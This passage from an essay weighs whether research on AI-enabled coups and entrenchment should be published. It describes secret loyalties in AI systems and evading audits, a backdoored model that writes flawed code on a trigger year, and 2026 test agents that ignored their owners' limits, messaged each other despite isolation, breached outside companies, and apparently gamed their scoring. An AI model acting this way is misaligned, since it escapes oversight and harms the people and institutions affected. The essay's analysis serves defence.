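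In the model, the value of a warning then depends on the chance that the event would otherwise happen, which over ten years is about 86% when λ is 0.2 and 18% when λ is 0.02. The benefit of publishing is that chance multiplied by d and by the chance that defenders who have heard the warning can prevent the event. A warning is now worth more when events are more frequent.

Researchers disagree about how permanent such a regime would be. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would have no force if machines did the work and the fighting, and that AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. Hadshar added in her interview with 80,000 Hours that rival powers helped to end Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and that a single global power would have no rivals. But she is generally sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and said that a decade of such rule would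 be bad enough to justify the work. The argument for early warning holds even if such a regime would eventually fall, as long as it could do great harm before anyone could remove it.

Irreversibility also makes it more dangerous to give someone the idea. The first person to entrench himself in this way will not have seen anyone else do it. He could have thought of it himself, heard it from an adviser, read about it or got it from an AI system. The view that rulers learn from other rulers' falls is therefore no reason to assume that published research wouldn't give him the idea. If he succeeded permanently, his might be the only case that mattered. An early warning is worth the risk only if it helps his opponents more than it helps him.

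Some events could warn defenders without defeating them. A failed coup would, and a successful one in a small country might, although Forethought fears that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to control over the rest of the world. Davidson also expects armies to take years to automate, and to do so visibly. Secret loyalties in AI systems would give no such warning. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that somebody could plant them within a few years and use them much later, so defenders against this method depend heavily on people who describe the danger in advance.

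### What rulers can already see

Researchers can make a rough judgement about a method by asking whether rulers have seen it work.

| Method | What rulers can already observe | What a publication could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coups and the gradual removal of checks on power | Hundreds of coups, and cases such as Venezuela and Hungary | Advice on avoiding other rulers' mistakes |
| AI surveillance | Police forces that use it and firms that sell it | Evidence about which systems work |
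| AI that carries out cyber attacks | Break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 | Ways to turn an attack into lasting control |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Laboratory demonstrations, and human spies | Ways to pass an audit |
| Automated forces loyal to one person | No example | The idea, and the order of the steps |

AI surveillance has the clearest precedent, since *AI-tocracy* documented purchases by Chinese police. Autocrats would learn nothing new from a report that they use such systems, but they might learn something from a careful study of which systems reduce protest. Sellers have an interest in exaggerating how well their systems work, so officials would value an independent assessment.

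Secret loyalties have only a laboratory precedent. Davidson describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model wrote secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. In April 2025 he thought such systems were not clever enough for sophisticated deception, and that thorough testing would probably expose them. But the experiment showed rulers, and everyone else, that hidden behaviour is possible in principle.

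Incidents in 2026 showed leaders what AI can do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

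Leaders now know that large numbers of agents can cooperate to break into a company. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and they were not serving anyone's political ambitions. The incidents did not show how a president could use such agents to stay in office or do without his soldiers.

If anything, a would-be dictator might have found them discouraging. The agents ignored limits that their owners had set, and he needs machines that obey. Hadshar similarly argues in a guide for 80,000 Hours that people who fear AI might turn on them should be less willing to seize power with it. But he could also conclude that he needs better ways of controlling AI, and researchers publish a great deal on that subject for reasons unrelated to coups.

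The table is not a reason to write only about methods with a precedent. A paper on an unprecedented method could teach rulers the most, but defenders have no past examples to learn from either. The important question in such cases is how much of the paper defenders need. For example, they need to know that an army of loyal machines is possible, who would have to approve it and what rules would prevent it, but few of them need to know how to deceive the inspectors.

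### Readers inside AI companies and armies

Most of the evidence about how rulers learn concerns heads of state and their security services, but the people most likely to misuse research on AI-enabled entrenchment include heads of AI companies, military officers and the staff who work for them. Many of them read English, follow technical publications and know some of the researchers. A foreign president may never hear of a paper that an engineer reads on the day it appears. When events are rare, raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the paper's contribution over ten years from 0.082 to about 0.74.

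Hadshar argues that the head of an AI company is unlikely to need a policy researcher's help to plan a coup. Most insiders would lose from a coup, and published research can help them prevent one. Davidson urges employees of AI companies to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to seek positive assurance that nobody is building a secret loyalty into the company's AI systems. To do either, they need to know what a secret loyalty is. A paper that reaches one ambitious executive probably also reaches hundreds of colleagues, and his plan would work only if they failed to notice it.

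This is convincing for general warnings but weaker for technical detail, because an engineer with access to the training process may be in the Goldilocks zone even if his chief executive is not. Well-meaning readers can also do damage. When AXRP's interviewer suggested that a worried employee might quietly add an instruction against coups to the code, Davidson was nervous because this is so similar to planting a secret loyalty.

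### Advice from language models

An aide can now describe his country's problem to a chatbot instead of searching for the right article. A model trained on published research may give him the main ideas of that research in his own language, adapted to his situation. This makes research more likely to reach a ruler, because human intermediaries, such as the professors who lecture to China's Politburo, are few and have limited time. It also lets people use research they could not have understood alone, which extends the Goldilocks zone to less capable readers.

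Developers can train models to refuse, and Forethought recommends rules that forbid AI systems from assisting with coups. These measures would stop some people, but not a government that controls its own model or an aide whose questions sound like ordinary policy research.

A better argument for publishing is that an AI system capable enough to make a coup possible could also plan one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the leader of an AI company who diverted 1% of its computing power might have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people looking for ways to seize power. That leader would not need the published research. The legislators and journalists who would have to stop the coup might have access only to weaker systems, so they would depend more on what researchers had published.

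This is probably the best reason to think published threat modelling will help defenders more than plotters in the long run. It applies less to the years before AI reaches that level, when a plotter could use human ideas to prepare, for instance by arranging who controls military contracts.

### Correcting rulers' mistakes

In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratisation since 1800 and concluded that in about two thirds of cases, rulers trying to keep power lost it through their own errors. They lost elections they had called or wars they had started, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began limited reforms they could not control, or chose a successor who turned out to be a democrat.

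If that is right, analysis that helps rulers avoid mistakes could be more dangerous than analysis that gives them a new method. If better advice had prevented one in 20 of these errors, about one democratisation in 30 would not have happened when it did.

But the errors came from bias as well as ignorance. Treisman points to overconfidence, for example, and an overconfident ruler is likely to dismiss a scholar who tells him he is wrong. Yanukovych misread his own defeat, and Russian officials held on to their belief in foreign plots. Opposition movements can also use Treisman's list to see when a ruler is vulnerable.

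The reply is less convincing for regimes that argue internally, as the Chinese researchers did about the Soviet collapse. AI advisers could widen the problem, since a ruler who wants an adviser that contradicts him might accept from a machine a criticism that none of his ministers would dare to make. The analysis that would help him most is ordinary political science about elections, elites and protest, so a rule covering only AI papers would do little to keep it from him.

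### A scramble for power

A paper could also change behaviour without teaching anyone a new method. If a president reads that company executives could use AI to overthrow him, he may take control of the companies. If the executives read that a president could build a loyal army, they may look for ways to disable it. Each side would see its own move as a precaution. Vance followed the same pattern when he responded to *AI 2027* by dwelling on China.

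In such a contest, each side will tend to see even safeguards as helping the other if they are aimed at itself. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but would also prevent a well-meaning company from building in a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight of companies could give officials more room to abuse their own position.

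Forethought argues that powerful people who agree early on rules for all sides can keep each other in check. That works if each side can see that the others are complying. Otherwise, a suspicious leader's safest course may be to sign the agreement and prepare anyway. Independent inspection would help more than further essays on the danger. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

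This is the hardest of the four objections to answer. It concerns what leaders believe about each other, which the model leaves out, so it would hold even if rulers learned every technique from events. Careful wording may reduce the danger. Events such as the break-ins of 2026 could also start a scramble without any research, and leaders who had never discussed binding rules would then have to invent them in a hurry.

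### Choosing how much to publish, and for whom

Shevlane and Dafoe note that AI researchers can choose what to release, from general findings and detailed results to code and finished tools, and can share some of it only with a smaller group. Each form helps different people. Code helps those who could not write it themselves, while a new insight helps skilled people who had not thought of it.

The general idea of AI-enabled entrenchment has been public since at least April 2025, when Forethought's report appeared. Leaving it out of a new paper hides little from a determined reader and may leave a legislator unaware of it. Withholding new technical detail about how to get past a particular safeguard is more useful, because only the people who maintain the safeguard need that detail. An author can send it to them and publish a summary that explains the kind of weakness and what would fix it.

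It is hard to choose who should receive sensitive findings. In computer security, researchers report a flaw to the company that made the program. Here the obvious recipients are AI companies and government agencies, whose leaders are among the likely plotters. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers so that no single supplier can compromise all of it. Researchers could similarly send sensitive findings to several bodies with different interests, such as a rival company, a legislative committee and an independent auditor. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but also makes it harder for any one of them to exploit the finding while the others know nothing about it.
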